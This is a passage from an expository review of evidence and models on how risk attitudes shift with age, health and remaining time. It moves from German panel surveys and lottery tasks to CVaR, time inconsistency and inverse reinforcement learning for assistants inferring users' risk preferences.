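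Dohmen and colleagues chose between these readings by replacing the survey year with that year's economic growth, assuming that people are more willing to take risks in good times. Growth goes up and down, so a regression can include it alongside age and birth year. The estimates then stay close to the larger figures. But if the whole population was becoming steadily more cautious for reasons unrelated to growth, the estimated effect of ageing would wrongly include that change.

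Two other statistical methods gave a smaller but still significant decline in the German data. So the decline itself seems fairly secure, but its size could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.023 standard deviations a year, or 0.4 to 0.9 over forty years.

Other panels also show a decline with age. *Life-Course Trajectories of Risk-Taking Propensity* (Liu, Bagaïni and colleagues, 2023) combined 26 samples with 187,733 people in 19 countries, all questioned at least three times. Willingness to take risks fell with age both in general and in particular areas of life, but the rate differed considerably between areas and between samples.

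### Countries where the decline is weak

*Propensity for Risk Taking Across the Life Span and Around the Globe* (Mata, Josef and Hertwig, 2016) used World Values Survey responses from 147,118 people in 77 countries. Respondents rated how similar they were to a person for whom adventure, taking risks and an exciting life are important. Their ratings of similarity fell with age in the vast majority of countries, though in some they hardly fell.

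Mata, Josef and Hertwig also built an index of hardship from each country's homicide rate, income per person, inequality, infant mortality, life expectancy and gender balance in primary schools. The age effects below are regression coefficients and are meant only for comparing countries. A more negative number means a steeper decline.

| Country | Hardship index | Age effect |
|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | −0.99 | −2.69 |
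| Germany | −1.01 | −2.28 |
| United States | −0.26 | −2.21 |
| Netherlands | −1.02 | −1.69 |
| Average of all countries | – | −1.43 |
| Japan | −1.07 | −0.55 |
| Mali | 1.74 | −0.44 |
| India | 0.34 | −0.30 |
| Nigeria | 1.53 | −0.11 |
| Bahrain | −0.79 | 0.05 |

The decline with age was flatter in countries with more hardship (r = 0.56), so the hardship index accounts for about 30% of the variation in the decline between countries. Japan and Bahrain are clear exceptions. People in countries with more hardship also tended to value risk slightly more overall (r = 0.24), although they can expect shorter lives. We would expect the opposite if a short future made people cautious.

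That is weak evidence against the time claim, because life expectancy is only one of six parts of the index and these countries differ in many other ways. People in different countries may also understand "adventure" differently. Since the survey questioned different people in each wave, the results can't separate the effect of being old from that of having grown up in a different period.

### Choices in behavioural tasks

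When researchers watch people gamble, the age effect depends on the task. Mata, Josef and colleagues (2011), in *Age differences in risky choice*, collected 29 comparisons between adults aged roughly 18–35 and 65–85, with 4,093 participants in total. They expressed each difference in standard deviations:

| Task | Older adults compared with younger ones | What players must learn from experience |
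|---|---|---|
| Iowa Gambling Task (choosing cards from four decks) | 0.28 bolder | The tempting decks lose money |
| Investment task (two stocks and a bond) | 0.46 bolder | Which stock is the good one |
| Balloon task | 0.38 more cautious | Pumping more usually pays |
| Sure amount or a gamble | 0.03 more cautious | Nothing |
| Blackjack | 0.07 more cautious | Nothing |
| Cambridge Gambling Task (betting on a hidden token) | 0.47 bolder | Nothing |

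Mata and colleagues attribute the age differences in the first three tasks to older adults learning more slowly. In the Iowa task, the risky decks look attractive at first, and players discover only gradually that those decks lose money over time. Someone who learns slowly keeps choosing them and appears bold. In the balloon task, beginners stop pumping too early, so a slow learner appears cautious. The same older adult could therefore appear risk-seeking in the Iowa task and risk-averse in the balloon task without any change in attitude toward risk.

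The figures for single tasks are less precise than they look. The balloon result, for example, comes from two studies with 196 participants. A sample of that size supports a range of about 0.1 to 0.7, but the published range is 0.31 to 0.44.

The near-zero result for choices between a sure amount and a gamble is harder to reconcile with the German lottery results, which imply a difference of 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations over 45 years. One possible reason is that the German sample represented the whole adult population, while older volunteers in several of the laboratory studies averaged 15 or 16 years of education. The effect of age may also be curved, which a comparison of two age groups would miss. Tymula and colleagues (2013), cited by Dohmen and colleagues, found that adolescents and elderly people were both more risk-averse than people in midlife, but their study had only 135 participants.

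In a much larger experiment, 25,189 people chose between safe and risky options on their phones (abstract quoted in Bownds, 2016). Older people did choose fewer gambles than younger people when they stood to win something, but about as many when they stood to lose.

Tasks and surveys may give different results for an individual even where they agree on average. Josef, Richter and colleagues (2016) found in *Stability and change in risk-taking propensity across the adult life span* that behaviour and self-reports followed similar paths with age, but the correlation between a person's behaviour and their self-report was small. An average decline with age is therefore a poor guide to how a particular 75-year-old will choose.

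### What a shorter horizon does in economic theory

The economist Paul Samuelson showed in 1969 that a shorter horizon need not change the share of wealth a person puts at risk. His result applies to people whose coefficient of relative risk aversion is the same at every level of wealth, when each year's returns are independent of the last and they have no income besides those returns.

Consider an investor with log utility. Each year she can hold cash, which earns nothing, or an asset that either doubles or halves with equal probability. If she puts a share x into the asset, her wealth is multiplied by 1 + x in a good year and by 1 − x/2 in a bad one. The logarithm of her final wealth is the logarithm of her present wealth plus a separate term for each year, so she should make the average term as large as possible every year:

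½ log(1 + x) + ½ log(1 − x/2).

The maximum is at x = 0.5, so she puts half her wealth into the asset whether she has thirty years left or one. A longer horizon makes an overall loss less likely but also makes a larger loss possible, and for this investor the two effects cancel. The investors in the earlier section behaved differently because they had a goal to reach by a set date.

The same reasoning applies to someone who spends her savings over the rest of her life. If she spreads wealth W evenly over L years, her total utility is L × log(W/L). Her coefficient of absolute risk aversion, Pratt's measure −u″/u′, is then 1/W for any L, so learning that she had five years to live instead of twenty would not change which bets she accepted.

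The result depends on the utility function. Suppose she needs 3 a year for necessities and gains utility only from what she spends beyond that. With savings of 100 and L years left, her coefficient of absolute risk aversion is 1/(100 − 3L), which falls from 1/40 with twenty years left to 1/85 with five. A shorter life makes her more willing to take risks because she has fewer years of necessities to pay for.

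### Future earnings as a cushion

Bodie, Merton and Samuelson (1992) added earnings to this theory. A young worker with small savings still has decades of pay to come, and she can work longer or harder if an investment goes badly. Both give her reason to take more risk with her savings.

Suppose she has log utility and savings of 100, and will earn a certain 20 a year for n more years, with no interest. Her total resources are 100 + 20n, so her absolute risk aversion over savings is 1/(100 + 20n):

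| Working years left | Total resources | Absolute risk aversion | What she would pay to avoid a coin flip for 10 | Best amount in the asset that doubles or halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 1/500 | 0.10 | 250 |
| 10 | 300 | 1/300 | 0.17 | 150 |
| 5 | 200 | 1/200 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 0 | 100 | 1/100 | 0.50 | 50 |

With twenty years left, the investor would borrow 150 to invest 250. At retirement she invests only 50. She always puts half of her total resources at risk, and her coefficient of relative risk aversion over those resources stays at 1. Her growing caution is therefore a derived risk attitude, caused by the fall in her total resources.

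The table compares people with the same savings. A worker who saved all her pay would retire with 500 and would be no more averse to the coin flip than she was twenty years earlier, although the share of her savings at risk would have fallen from 250% to 50%. Future pay also has to be reasonably safe to justify taking more risk, so someone whose job depends on the stock market has less reason to hold shares when young.

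In this model caution rises as working life runs out, so it should stop rising once a person retires, however few years of life remain. This agrees with the flattening that Dohmen and colleagues found around 65. But in the table caution rises fastest just before retirement, while in the surveys it rises steadily from early adulthood. The cushion also can't explain much of the age effect in small lotteries, because a prize of a few hundred euros is tiny compared with most people's lifetime resources.

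### Why a short life might favour risk

Life-history theory, a branch of evolutionary biology, examines how organisms divide time and energy between growth, survival and reproduction. Mata, Josef and Hertwig describe two strategies at opposite ends of a scale. Avoiding danger and investing in a few children works best where life is safe and predictable. Where many die young whatever they do, being careful brings less benefit, and taking risks to have children early may leave more descendants. This is similar to Clark's asset-protection principle, since someone with a short future has less to protect.

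The flatter curves in harsh countries fit this theory, but the decline within countries fits it less well. As Mata, Josef and Hertwig acknowledge, very old people have little time left to reproduce, so the theory could lead us to expect a peak of risk-taking in old age. The surveys show no such peak. Rogers (1994) suggested that this is because old people can still help their descendants by passing on resources, which they could lose by taking risks.

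"Risk" also has a second sense in the theory. A young man who expects to die early may smoke or drive dangerously because he gives little weight to later harm, even if he doesn't prefer a gamble to a sure payment equal to its average payoff.

### Fear of illness and death in a pandemic

Boon-Falleur, Dormont and Chevallier (2022), in *Does higher perceived risk of morbidity and mortality decrease risk-taking?*, tested how expected illness and death affect choices about money. They surveyed people across France in June 2020, just after the first wave of COVID-19, and analysed 3,353 responses. Each person estimated their chances of catching the virus, becoming very ill and dying, on a scale from 1% to 25%. They also made five choices between a 50% chance of €300 and various sure amounts.

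Comparing worried and unworried people could mislead, because bold people may expose themselves more to the virus and so have good reason to expect infection. The researchers therefore used the share of the population that had died of COVID-19 in each of 96 areas as an instrumental variable, something that affects perceived danger but should have no other connection with risk attitude. People in areas with more deaths did feel in greater danger, and the early spread of the virus depended largely on chance.

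In the model, higher perceived danger made people more risk-averse (coefficient −1.17, standard error 0.11). The direction agrees with both halves of the hypothesis, but the size is hard to believe. In the researchers' simpler regression, people over 65 scored only 0.14 lower than people aged 35 to 44, so one step up in perceived danger would have about eight times the effect of an age difference of roughly thirty years.

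The method also fails if local deaths influenced risk-taking in some other way. Areas with many deaths may have had more bereavement and more damage to local businesses, for instance. Because everyone in an area shares the same death rate, the study has far fewer independent comparisons than its 3,353 responses.

A shorter expected life also probably did not cause the caution. People who expect to die sooner should be less willing to wait for money, but Boon-Falleur and colleagues found no consistent effect on patience. People who felt in low or high danger were less patient than those in between. The researchers suggest that people avoided gambles because they might lose money or their job if they became ill. That would be background risk, which can make someone cautious at any life expectancy.

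Fear of the virus doesn't explain older people's caution in this sample either. Those over 65 felt in less danger than people aged 35 to 44, perhaps because they were staying at home, but they still took fewer risks.

### Other explanations for the age pattern

The evidence that declining cognition explains age differences in risk-taking is strongest for tasks that require learning. Mata and colleagues found hardly any overall age difference when players knew the odds from the start, which suggests that learning accounts for much of the difference in other tasks. Declining cognition explains the survey results less well, because answering a question about one's willingness to take risks requires no learning, and reported willingness starts to fall long before most people have trouble with memory. Dohmen and colleagues cite Bonsang and Dohmen (2015), which links cognitive ageing to lower willingness,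 but they don't estimate how much of the decline in their own data it explains.

Older people may also want different things. Some psychologists argue that as people age, they care more about their emotional wellbeing, or about preventing losses instead of pursuing gains. But Mata and colleagues found no clear difference between the effect of age on risk-taking for gains and for losses. In the phone experiment, risk-taking declined with age only when people could win. This suggests that prizes become less attractive, not that losses become more frightening. The abstract that Bownds quotes suggests the loss of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward and risk-taking, as a possible cause, but the experiment recorded choices and could not measure dopamine.

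Family and work account for part of the pattern. When Mata, Josef and Hertwig controlled for whether people had children, a spouse, a job and a primary education, the average age effect shrank by 28%, from −1.98 to −1.43. Having children had the largest influence. By contrast, Dohmen and colleagues found that income and education made almost no difference to the German and Dutch curves.

Worse health probably explains some of the decline as well. The health shocks that Decker and Schmitz studied, which were sudden losses of strength, lowered willingness as much as five to ten years of ageing would, and about 5% of participants had one in any two years. Averaged over all participants, this is a drop of about 0.006 standard deviations every two years, compared with a total decline of 0.024 to 0.044 with age. These shocks would account for between an eighth and a quarter of the German decline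 if they were all permanent. Slower deterioration could add to this share, and recovery would reduce it. Among older Americans, Sahm (2012) found a modest decline with age even though serious illness had no clear effect.

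## Ways to represent a risk attitude that depends on circumstances

A worker near retirement, a patient waiting for a prognosis and a player down to one health point may all turn down the same gamble for different reasons. A model of a person has to represent the reason in some part of its structure, which can be the person's tastes, the description of their situation, the weight they give to bad outcomes, or how far ahead they look. Two models that represent it in different parts can make the same prediction for every choice so far and still predict the next one differently.

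Suppose, for example, that an observer watches someone play a ten-round health-point game with one health point. The observer records that the player chooses the safe option with ten and six rounds left, and the risky option with three rounds and one round left. A player who wants the highest average score would make the same choices. The observer must then predict two new choices. In the first, the player has two health points and ten rounds left. In the second, the player still has one health point, but the organisers add ten rounds when three are left, so thirteen remain. The score-maximising player gambles in the first case and plays safe in the second.

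### A single coefficient with noise

The simplest model gives the person one coefficient of relative risk aversion, ρ, and allows for mistakes:

P(risky) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ[U(risky) − U(safe)])).

U is the expected utility of an option's points under ρ, and θ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At θ = 0 they choose at random. The observer needs to know only the prizes and the odds.

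The four choices are identical in this model because the prizes and odds were the same each time. Two choices were safe and two were risky, so the best fit is an even chance of either. The observer can get that fit from a ρ of about 0.8, which makes the options equally good, or from a θ of zero, which makes ρ irrelevant. Either way, the model treats a regular response to the situation as noise and predicts a 50% chance of the risky option in both new choices.

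A fixed utility curve can also predict implausible choices when the stakes change. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) make this objection to exponential utility in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, citing a theorem by Rabin (2000). Someone with exponential utility who only just refuses a coin flip to lose $100 or gain $110 would also refuse to risk losing $800 on a coin flip, however much they could win.

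### A fixed goal with the situation in the state

The second model keeps the goal constant and describes the situation more fully. With h health points and n rounds left, the value of the game is

V(h, n) = max{1 + V(h, n − 1), 0.8[3 + V(h, n − 1)] + 0.2V(h − 1, n − 1)},

and V is zero when h or n is zero. This fits all four choices without any risk parameter, and it predicts both new ones correctly.

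If the observer adds noise, the model also predicts where mistakes should be most common. With one health point, the safe option is better by about 1.0 point when ten rounds are left but by only 0.2 when six are left, so mistaken gambles should be more common at six. With two health points and ten rounds left, gambling is better by only about 0.3, so the prediction of a gamble there is fairly weak.

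The observer has to know the rules, the odds and the goal. If they wrongly believed that reaching zero health erased the score, the model would predict four safe choices, and the two gambles would show the error. If the observer had recorded only the first two choices, both versions of the rules would have fitted the data.

The game has a known last round, but a life doesn't. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, give a version for an unknown end:

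V(x, t) = max E[∫ (S(τ)/S(t)) R(τ) dτ],

where x is the state, R is the reward at time τ, the integral runs from the present time t onwards, and S(τ)/S(t) is the chance that someone still going at t will still be going at τ. If the danger of ending never changes, and the rewards and the rest of the situation don't depend on the date either, elapsed time drops out of the problem. Otherwise the best choice can depend on the date even though the goal is the same.

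Suppose the health-point game had a fixed probability of ending after each round. A player with one health point would then make the same choice every round, playing safe if the probability was below one in eight and taking the risk if it was above. If the player didn't know the probability, each round after which the game continued would be evidence that it was low. Someone who feared a quick end might start boldly and grow cautious, whereas a player counting down to a known last round does the opposite. Under Schultheis and colleagues' formula for this kind of learning, an expected danger of 20% a year could, for example, fall to 10% after ten years of survival. A patient who has lived for a decade with a disease of unknown severity could reasonably become more careful because their future now looks longer.

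This model fails when a player's caution doesn't come from the situation. A player in the last round has nothing left to protect, so if they still take the safe point, the model also needs a coefficient on the score. That coefficient would estimate the player's underlying risk attitude, provided the rest of the description is right.

### A utility function that changes with condition

A state-dependent utility function lets the curve itself move:

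u(x; h, n) = x^(1 − ρ(h, n)) / (1 − ρ(h, n)),

or log x when ρ is 1. If the observer applies it to each round's points, the four choices require ρ to be above about 0.8 at ten and six rounds and below it at three and one. The line ρ = 0.6 + 0.04n does this.

The line correctly predicts the safe choice when thirteen rounds remain. But the observer could have written it in terms of the round number. In a ten-round game, round 8 is always the round with three left, so ρ = 1.04 − 0.04 × (round number) fits the four choices just as well, and the observer can't tell from those choices which line to use. When the organisers add ten rounds, the player is still in round 8, so this second line predicts a gamble.

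The extra health point is a harder case because h was 1 in every recorded choice. If the observer leaves health out of the formula, the model predicts that the player will still play safe with two health points. If the observer includes it, the recorded choices are consistent with any prediction.

Choosing a formula in advance narrows the possibilities, but the formula may be wrong. *Dynamic Mean-Variance Asset Allocation in General Incomplete Markets* (2024) ranks investments by their expected return, weighted by a factor that may change with time, minus their variance divided by the investor's current wealth. A coin flip that wins or loses $10 has a variance of 100, so the penalty is 1 for someone who owns $100 and 5 for someone who owns $20. This makes caution depend on a reserve, in this case wealth, without adding a parameter to estimate.

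State-dependent utility is the right form when a person's condition changes what an outcome is worth to them, as illness may change the value of money. For example, a hiking holiday is worth little to someone who can't walk. That fact can't be derived by planning in the second model, so the observer has to supply it or learn it from choices made in both conditions.

### A risk measure with a changing level

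The fourth form changes how much weight a person gives to bad outcomes. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of the worst outcomes:

CVaR_α(Z) = the mean of Z over its worst fraction α.

At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α approaches zero, it approaches the worst possible outcome. The risky option gives zero points in the worst 20% of cases, so its CVaR is zero up to α = 0.2 and 3(α − 0.2)/α beyond that. It equals the safe option's 1 point at α = 0.3. The player should therefore have an α below 0.3 when playing safe and above 0.3 when gambling.

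The rule α = 1/n gives 0.10, 0.17, 0.33 and 1 for the four choices, so it fits them all without any parameters to estimate. It correctly predicts that the player chooses safety with thirteen rounds left, but wrongly predicts safety with two health points. The rule α = h²/n fits the four choices equally well and predicts both of these cases correctly, but the record gives no reason to prefer it. Both rules wrongly predict safety with one health point and four rounds left, where α is 0.25 and the player gambles.

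Singh and colleagues use a wider family called coherent risk measures, which includes CVaR. One of the family's axioms is that adding a sure amount to every outcome changes the measured risk by exactly that amount. A person who follows such a measure with a fixed α would therefore bet the same way whether rich or poor. A reserve can affect their bets only through the future consequences that the model includes or through a change in α.

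Coherent risk measures do have an advantage over expected utility. Most people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mix, whichever colour wins. No utility function over the prizes explains this preference, but a coherent risk measure can, because it is equivalent to taking the worst average over a set of possible odds. Such a measure may suit patients who don't trust a prognosis.

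### A fixed goal with changing foresight

People may also keep the same goal but look different distances ahead. In the health-point game, the player would then work out the best choice as if only the next d rounds existed, where d depends on the state.

A player with one health point who looks at most four rounds ahead, counting the current one, always gambles. The two safe choices, made with ten and six rounds left, therefore imply that the player was looking at least five rounds ahead. The two gambles are not evidence of planning depth, because a player would make them at any depth. With a second health point, the model predicts a gamble however far ahead the player looks. With thirteen rounds left, it predicts a safe choice only if the player is still looking at least five rounds ahead. An observer who assumed full planning could mistake a short-sighted player for one who likes risk.

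Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, applied this idea to 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. Their model learns one reward function and a separate policy for each planning depth, then mixes the policies:

P(action | state) = Σ P(depth | state) × P(action | state, depth).

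The depths ranged from 2 to 10 steps on the road and from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds on the highway. Rewards beyond these depths still counted through a learned estimate, so the cutoff was softer than in the health-point example.

On held-out episodes, the model's most likely action matched the participant's 64.7% of the time for crossing and 71.8% for overtaking. The match rates were 61.7% and 67.5% for a version that kept the mixture of planning depths fixed within each episode, and 54.9% and 62.9% for the standard method with unlimited planning. Letting foresight vary from moment to moment therefore helped, though most of the gain for crossing came from limiting how far ahead the model planned.

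How danger affects foresight is less clear. Near a car, the fitted model shifted towards shallow planning in the crossing task and towards deep planning on the highway. The highway shift reproduced only weakly when the researchers retrained the model. They note that the inferred depth is a proxy, which an experiment could test by putting people under time pressure.

### Which forms extrapolate

| Form | Fit to the four choices | Two health points, ten rounds left | Ten rounds added with three left |
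|---|---|---|---|
| Single coefficient | Even chance each time | 50% risky | 50% risky |
| Fixed goal, full state | All four | Risky | Safe |
| State-dependent utility | All four | Safe if health is left out, otherwise undetermined | Safe if it uses rounds left, risky if it uses the round number |
| CVaR with α = 1/n | All four | Safe | Safe |
| Fixed goal, varying depth | All four | Risky | Safe if depth is at least five |
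| Score-maximising player | – | Risky | Safe |

The two fixed-goal forms can handle an extra health point they have never encountered because the rules of the game say what a health point does. The state-dependent utility and the CVaR rule, as applied here to one round at a time, have no such knowledge. They record how choices varied with rounds left and extend the pattern along whatever line the observer drew. (If the observer applied CVaR to the whole remaining score with α = 1, it would simply be the fixed-goal model.)

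The comparison favours the fixed-goal model because the player was built to maximise the average score. A real player might dislike losing a health point for its own sake, and so play safe with two left as well. The observer could add that dislike to the reward, but only after seeing evidence of it.

A record of past choices also predicts new ones well when circumstances stay the same. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a program that copied participants' actions, with no reward or planning, matched 68.9% of actions in the crossing task and 79.4% on the highway, better than any model that inferred a reward. The held-back episodes had new road layouts or traffic but the same rules. An assistant that must predict next week's choices from last week's might do well to copy them if the person's life hasn't changed. After a diagnosis or a retirement, the copied pattern may no longer apply.

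### Plans that a later self rejects

Suppose a woman is risk-neutral when healthy and has square-root utility, a coefficient of 0.5, when ill. She is healthy now but will be recovering from surgery next year, when she is due to receive $40. For $5 today, she can buy the right to swap the $40 for a coin flip between $100 and nothing. By her present standard the flip is worth $50, so she pays. Next year the flip is worth only $25 to her, so she takes the $40. Because she spent $5 on a right she didn't use, she ends up with $35 instead of a certain $40.

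Her plan is time-inconsistent, meaning that when the time comes, she no longer prefers the choice she planned. *Here, there and everywhere* (Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo, 2026) distinguishes three ways to deal with this. A naive agent replans at every step as if it would never change its mind again, and loses the $5. A precommitted agent binds itself to the original plan, which here gives $45 on average after the fee. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choice, so it doesn't pay the fee and receives $40.

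They trace this kind of inconsistency to a criterion of the form

J(t, x) = E[ξ(x, X_T)],

with a similar term for rewards along the way. Here X_T is the state at the end, and x is the state the agent is in now. As the agent's state changes, x changes with it, so the agent judges the same future by a new standard.

A state-dependent utility can avoid this problem. If illness changes what money is worth, the healthy woman should already value next year's money as her ill self will. She would then prefer the $40 today as well, and would never pay the fee. The problem arises only if the model uses the person's present health to value every future outcome. Anyone who writes "risk aversion rises as health falls" into an AI system's model has to specify whether an outcome's value depends on the person's health now or on their health when the outcome occurs.

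Derived caution does not have this problem. Suppose a player with two health points and ten rounds left plans to gamble and, if they lose a point, to play safe until four rounds remain. When they lose a point and start playing safe, their attitude to risk appears to have changed, but they are following their original plan and still agree with it.

Even at a fixed risk level, a risk measure can lead an agent to plan one choice and then make another. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example with α = 0.1, meaning that the agent maximizes the average of its worst 10% of outcomes. The agent has a 90% chance of receiving 2 and a 10% chance of reaching a second choice, where it can take zero for certain or accept a gamble with a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 2. At the start, the worst 10% of outcomes are those in which it reaches the second choice.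 The gamble would raise their average from 0 to 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, so the agent plans to take it. Once the agent reaches the second choice, the worst 10% of the gamble's outcomes is the loss of 2, so it takes the zero.

One solution is to change α on purpose. If α rises from 0.1 to 1 when the agent reaches the second choice, the agent sticks to the plan, because all the outcomes there belong to the original worst tenth. A varying risk parameter can therefore cause inconsistency if it follows the person's condition, or prevent it if it follows the original plan. Adjusting α to follow the plan makes the agent bolder after bad luck, which is the reverse of the health claim if the bad luck is an illness. In Gagne and Dayan's simulation of a path above a lava pit, the precommitted agent kept heading for its goal after slipping towards the edge. It would have given up if it had started from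 that spot with the same α.

The other solution is to nest the measure, so that each step applies CVaR to the next step's CVaR. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) reports that every risk measure whose rankings never reverse over time is built from one-step measures in this way. Nesting can make an agent extremely cautious. When Gagne and Dayan added a loss of 5 that had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring even after the agent reached the second choice, the nested agent preferred a certain loss of 4 at the start.

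The solution that adjusts α is also harder to compute than researchers had thought. Gagne and Dayan followed a 2015 method that stores the current α as part of the state. Hau and colleagues showed in 2023 that this method can return the wrong policy. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, found a decision problem in which no single policy of this kind is best for every starting α. They recommend training a separate policy for each level of caution. An AI system that served many principals could therefore not rely on one such policy and give it each person's α as input.

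Berton, De Donno and Maggis (2025), in *On consistency of optimal portfolio choice for state-dependent exponential utilities*, call an investment problem consistent if the best plan for a short horizon is also the beginning of the best plan for a longer one. With exponential utility and constant risk aversion, this holds only if the size of the market's Sharpe ratio at every future date is known in advance. If the ratio varies unpredictably, plans can still be consistent if risk aversion varies in exactly the right relation to the market. With log utility, plans are always consistent.

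The health-point player fails this test because, with one health point, the player gambles in the first round of a four-round game but plays safe in the first round of a ten-round game. This failure isn't irrational, since a player in a four-round game has no reason to prepare for rounds beyond the fourth. An assistant that sees a principal abandon a plan should check whether the horizon has changed before concluding that the principal's risk attitude has.

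### Separating the person from the condition

A woman who plays safe may be a cautious person or a bold one having a bad week. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, built simulated household agents that keep these two things apart. Each agent has a persona, a fixed list of seven weights for values such as achievement, pleasure, physical security and looking after the home. Its energy and hunger belong to the state, which changes as it acts. The agent, which uses a language model to choose its goals, tries to maximise

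Σ w · ΔV_t,

where w is the list of weights and ΔV_t is the gain in each value at step t. The weights never depend on how tired the agent is.

The researchers crossed five personas with two starting conditions, "rested and full" and "exhausted and hungry". An agent with the achiever persona that started out exhausted slept first and then pursued its achievements. When two agents started in the same neutral condition, the one that valued pleasure relaxed and the one that valued stewardship cleaned. Someone who saw only the exhausted achiever's first hour might have concluded that it cared mostly about rest.

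These two scenarios were selected, and the designers chose the personas, so the system didn't have to discover them from anyone's behaviour. The separation also didn't make personas easier to recognise. When a language model inferred each agent's values from its actions, the rank correlation with the true weights was 0.80, compared with 0.75 to 0.81 for four simpler designs. None of the seven weights represents a risk attitude.

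The same design would still be useful for risk. Its simplest version is

ρ(person, condition) = trait of the person + shift due to the condition.

If an observer has only seen someone while ill, and that person's choices imply a ρ of 0.9, the trait could be 0.5 and the shift 0.4, or the trait could be 0.8 and the shift 0.1. Seeing more choices during the same illness won't show which is right. The observer needs to see the person in another condition, or learn from other people how much the illness usually shifts ρ. The first is impossible for someone with a lifelong illness, and a "true" trait apart from the illness may not mean anything for them.

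A condition may also shift some people's risk attitudes more than others'. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, hunger seemed to make people's risk-taking more alike. If that effect is real, the model needs a second number for how much a condition reduces the differences between people.

Including health and remaining time in the planning problem avoids part of this difficulty. With one health point and ten rounds left, a score-maximiser and a naturally cautious player both play safe. In the last round, health can no longer affect later rounds, so only the cautious player still takes the sure point. The observer can learn how cautious a player is from that round and use this in the others.

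### When data are few

Four choices are weak evidence. A player who tossed a coin would produce any particular sequence of four one time in sixteen, so four choices can't easily rule out a single coefficient with noise. An observer who used a separate coefficient for every combination of two health levels and ten horizons would have to estimate twenty numbers, and would mostly be fitting noise.

There is some evidence that simpler models predict better in new settings. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) tested how well models predicted people's risk preferences over two-outcome lotteries in settings they had not been trained on. Economic models transferred more reliably than two flexible machine-learning algorithms. Gagne and Dayan's results also favour simpler models. They fitted choices from 792 people who each completed 200 trials of a two-stage learning game. After a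 penalty for the extra parameters, adding CVaR improved the fit slightly on average, but the more complicated model better described only about 40% of individuals. All three versions of CVaR fitted equally well, so 200 trials per person were not enough to tell which version people use.

But risk attitude did help to explain some people's choices, and for many of them the estimated α was below 0.2, which is strong aversion. The model without risk made them look like slow learners, or like people who repeat their choices out of habit. Simple models can make systematic errors of this kind, which may become serious just when a person's circumstances change.

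The number of parameters is also a poor measure of how much a model assumes. The fixed-goal model of the health-point game has no risk parameter, while the single-coefficient model has one, because the fixed-goal model derives its predictions from the game's rules. Singh and colleagues fitted a flexible risk measure to ten people following an erratic car in a driving simulator. With about a minute of driving data from each person, their method predicted behaviour better than a risk-neutral model did, especially when a collision was possible. It needed so little data because it already had a model of how the cars moved, but it treated each driver's risk attitude as constant.

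An observer that has seen only a few choices should probably work on describing the situation before letting the risk attitude vary in more ways. For a sick principal, that means finding out about bills, insurance and prognosis. A confident but mistaken description would produce precise but wrong answers, as it would if the observer had misread what happens to the score at zero health. One extra observation, in a situation where two descriptions predict different choices, may therefore be more useful than many repetitions of the same choice.

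## Inferring a shifting risk attitude from behaviour

### Judging each round alone

An observer who watches the health-point game but considers only the points on offer in each round will make a predictable error. With one health point and ten rounds left, a player who wants the highest average score takes the sure 1 point over the 80% chance of 3. Suppose the observer explains this with the utility function x^(1 − ρ), where ρ is a coefficient of relative risk aversion below 1. The sure point has a utility of 1 for any ρ, and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8 × 3^(1 − ρ). The choice therefore implies

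0.8 × 3^(1 − ρ) < 1, or ρ > 1 − log 1.25 / log 3 = 0.797.

With two health points the same player gambles, so ρ must be below 0.797. To the observer, losing a health point seems to have made the player more risk-averse, although the true coefficient is zero in both cases.

More careful measurement only makes the error more convincing. Suppose the organisers vary the risky prize in a single round and leave the later rounds as they were. The player accepts the gamble if the prize is at least (1 + 0.2L)/0.8, where L is the future value that the player would lose along with the health point. An observer who ignores L can still turn the smallest acceptable prize into a coefficient:

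| Rounds left | Smallest acceptable prize, one health point | Apparent coefficient | Smallest acceptable prize, two health points | Apparent coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.27 | 0.85 | 2.60 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 3.27 | 0.81 | 2.03 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 2.71 | 0.78 | 1.56 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.85 | 0.64 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |

The apparent coefficient rises as health falls and declines smoothly as fewer rounds remain. People can easily mistake such a regular pattern for a law about how preferences change.

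The error matters when someone applies the estimate to other decisions. An assistant that took 0.85 as the player's lasting attitude would value the earlier lottery ticket, which pays $280 on average, at about $238. It would therefore advise the player to sell the ticket for $250, and this player would lose $30 on average by selling.

### Different goals behind the same choices

Including health points and remaining rounds in the description removes this error if the observer also knows how the player plans, but observers usually don't. Kim and colleagues note that many pairs of a reward function and a planning process can generate the same behaviour, citing Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) and Skalse and Abate (2023).

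Such pairs are easy to construct for the health-point game. One player wants points and plans to the last round. Another considers only the current round but dislikes losing health as much as giving up L points. The gamble is worth 2.4 − 0.2L to the second player, so if L is above 7, they play safe, as the planner does. No choice in the game would rule out even an absurd third player, who wants as few points as possible but always chooses the action that serves that goal worst.

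Watching more rounds would not help, because the three players act the same way in every position. The observer also cannot rely on the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's title states that Occam's razor is insufficient for inferring the preferences of irrational agents. The observer has to assume something about how people plan, or find evidence from outside the game.

The choice of explanation affects what an assistant should do. If the organisers announced that the game would continue even at zero health, the planner would want to gamble every time, while the player who hates losing health would still want to play safe. An assistant that had predicted both players perfectly before this change would still serve one of them badly if it had inferred the wrong goal.

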